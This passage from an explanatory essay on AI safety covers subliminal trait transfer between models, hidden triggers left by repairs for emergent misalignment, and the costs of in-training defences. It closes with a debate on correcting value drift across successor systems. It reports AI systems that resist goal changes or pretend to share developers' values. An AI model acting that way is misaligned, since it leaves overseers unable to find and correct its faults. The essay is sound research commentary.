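Traits therefore did transfer between different models, but usually weakly. Transfer was more reliable with another method of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. Excluding those names from the training sharply reduced the transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using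 Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can cross between models when the training questions cover many subjects.

The explanations still conflict in places. In the Pythia models, how often the teacher used each number carried much of the signal, whereas earlier work on larger models found that the order of the numbers mattered. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect requires training that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues produced it without such training.

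Inheritance of this kind isn't exact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher prefers owls, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or just the concept of an owl, so a student that names owls may not prefer them. Hidden triggers and some abilities can also pass from teacher to student.

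Most of the detailed experiments used small models, but GPT-4o became misaligned after training on numbers generated by another copy of GPT-4o. Harmful traits can therefore be passed on in the same way as a harmless taste for owls. A developer who finds nothing objectionable in a successor's training data has not shown that the successor won't inherit its predecessor's faults.

### Repairs that leave a trigger

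If a successor does inherit a fault, its developers can try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common repairs for emergent misalignment and found that each could leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, which they call conditional misalignment. The first repair, mixing good data with the bad, produced the model that gave misaligned answers about a fishing trip but not about a road trip.

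The second repair is to train the model on good data afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they told it to format its answers as code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. The repair mostly worked, and the remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

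The third repair gives the model an innocent reason for the bad examples. After training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, as Betley's group had found with GPT-4o. But the harmless context had partly hidden the effect. When a question came with a note about preparing teaching materials, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

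A variant called inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that calls for the bad behaviour, so that the model can follow the instruction without changing its character. The researchers applied it to the 90 facts that point to Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for those facts. With it, seven out of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when the training instruction was present. Some models also called themselves Hitler after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because its wording was similar to that of the training instruction.

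These repairs still reduce harm, and training a model on its own answers, or on answers that include its reasoning, made the hidden misbehaviour rarer. But after such repairs, a good average score is weak evidence that the misbehaviour is gone. Suppose a model gives harmful answers a quarter of the time in a context that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000. A test with 1,000 typical conversations would have a 78% chance of finding no harmful answers, while ten million conversations with the public would produce about 2,500. Monitoring a model's persona directions might reveal a problem that its answers don't, but only if the monitoring also covers the context where the problem occurs.

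### What prevention costs

Developers could try to stop the damage during training instead. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several ways to do this in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence should prevent harmful answers to general questions without stopping the model from learning its narrow task, even when that task is a bad one. Averaged over the four subjects, the results were:

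| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for changing the model's answers | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Mixing in 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
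| Mixing in 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

In the third row, researchers push the model's activations towards evil during training, so training doesn't have to move the weights in that direction. They stop pushing when training ends. Another defence, which penalised changes in the network's internal activity rather than in its answers, had almost no effect.

Every successful defence had a drawback. The penalty on changed answers stopped the model from learning an unfamiliar but harmless task, simplifying algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. It scored 0% on the first level of this task, compared with 30% after ordinary training. When a smaller model learned mathematics from rewards, ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with the evil direction added left it at 66% or lowered it to 38%, depending on how strongly the direction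 was added.

Mixing in selected examples gave the best overall result. Kaczér and colleagues chose good answers to which an ordinary model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, and left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. The defence added little overhead and barely interfered with learning. But it is a form of the mixing that left hidden triggers in Dubiński's models, and Kaczér's team measured broad misalignment with eight questions in three formats, which is too few contexts to rule such triggers out.

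### Can people keep correcting the drift?

Katja Grace, who also doubted that small errors in learned values would be disastrous, argued that each successor AI system doesn't need to inherit exactly the right values if people can keep correcting these systems. The world is already full of people and companies whose aims differ from the common good, and laws and social pressure mostly keep them in check. As long as AI systems don't take over abruptly, Grace argued, the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows.

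A small addition to the drift calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that each new version moves 0.05 further in the same direction, but that people also remove a fixed fraction *k* of the gap that has built up between the previous version and the values they want. The gap then levels off at 0.05/*k*:

| Share of the gap corrected per version | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
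| 10% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5.0 |

Even weak correction keeps the drift finite, but the size of the gap depends on how much correction happens *per version*. If AI helped a company release new versions ten times as often, but its staff could correct no more per year than before, the share corrected per version might fall from 10% to 1%. The gap would then grow from 0.5 to 5.0, even though the individual steps were no larger.

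Correction also depends on the systems' cooperation. Steve Byrnes, another participant in the debate about Grace's argument, pointed out that an AI that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then change course later, even if AI developed very quickly. Such a system could be safe even if its other values were quite imperfect.

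Everitt's realistic agent resists any change to its goal. A system that pretends to share its developers' values also resists change, because the developers won't try to correct a fault they can't see. AI systems might also change what people want, in which case the values of the people correcting the systems would drift too.

Byrnes's argument therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The successors don't all have to inherit a complete and exact set of human values, but they do have to inherit the willingness to accept correction, and a long series of small modifications could wear that down, like Gandhi's pacifism. This willingness is the trait that most needs a firm limit on how far it can change. Developers could test every version for it against the same fixed standard, and keep the ability to shut down the latest version and restore an earlier one without the latest version's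 consent.
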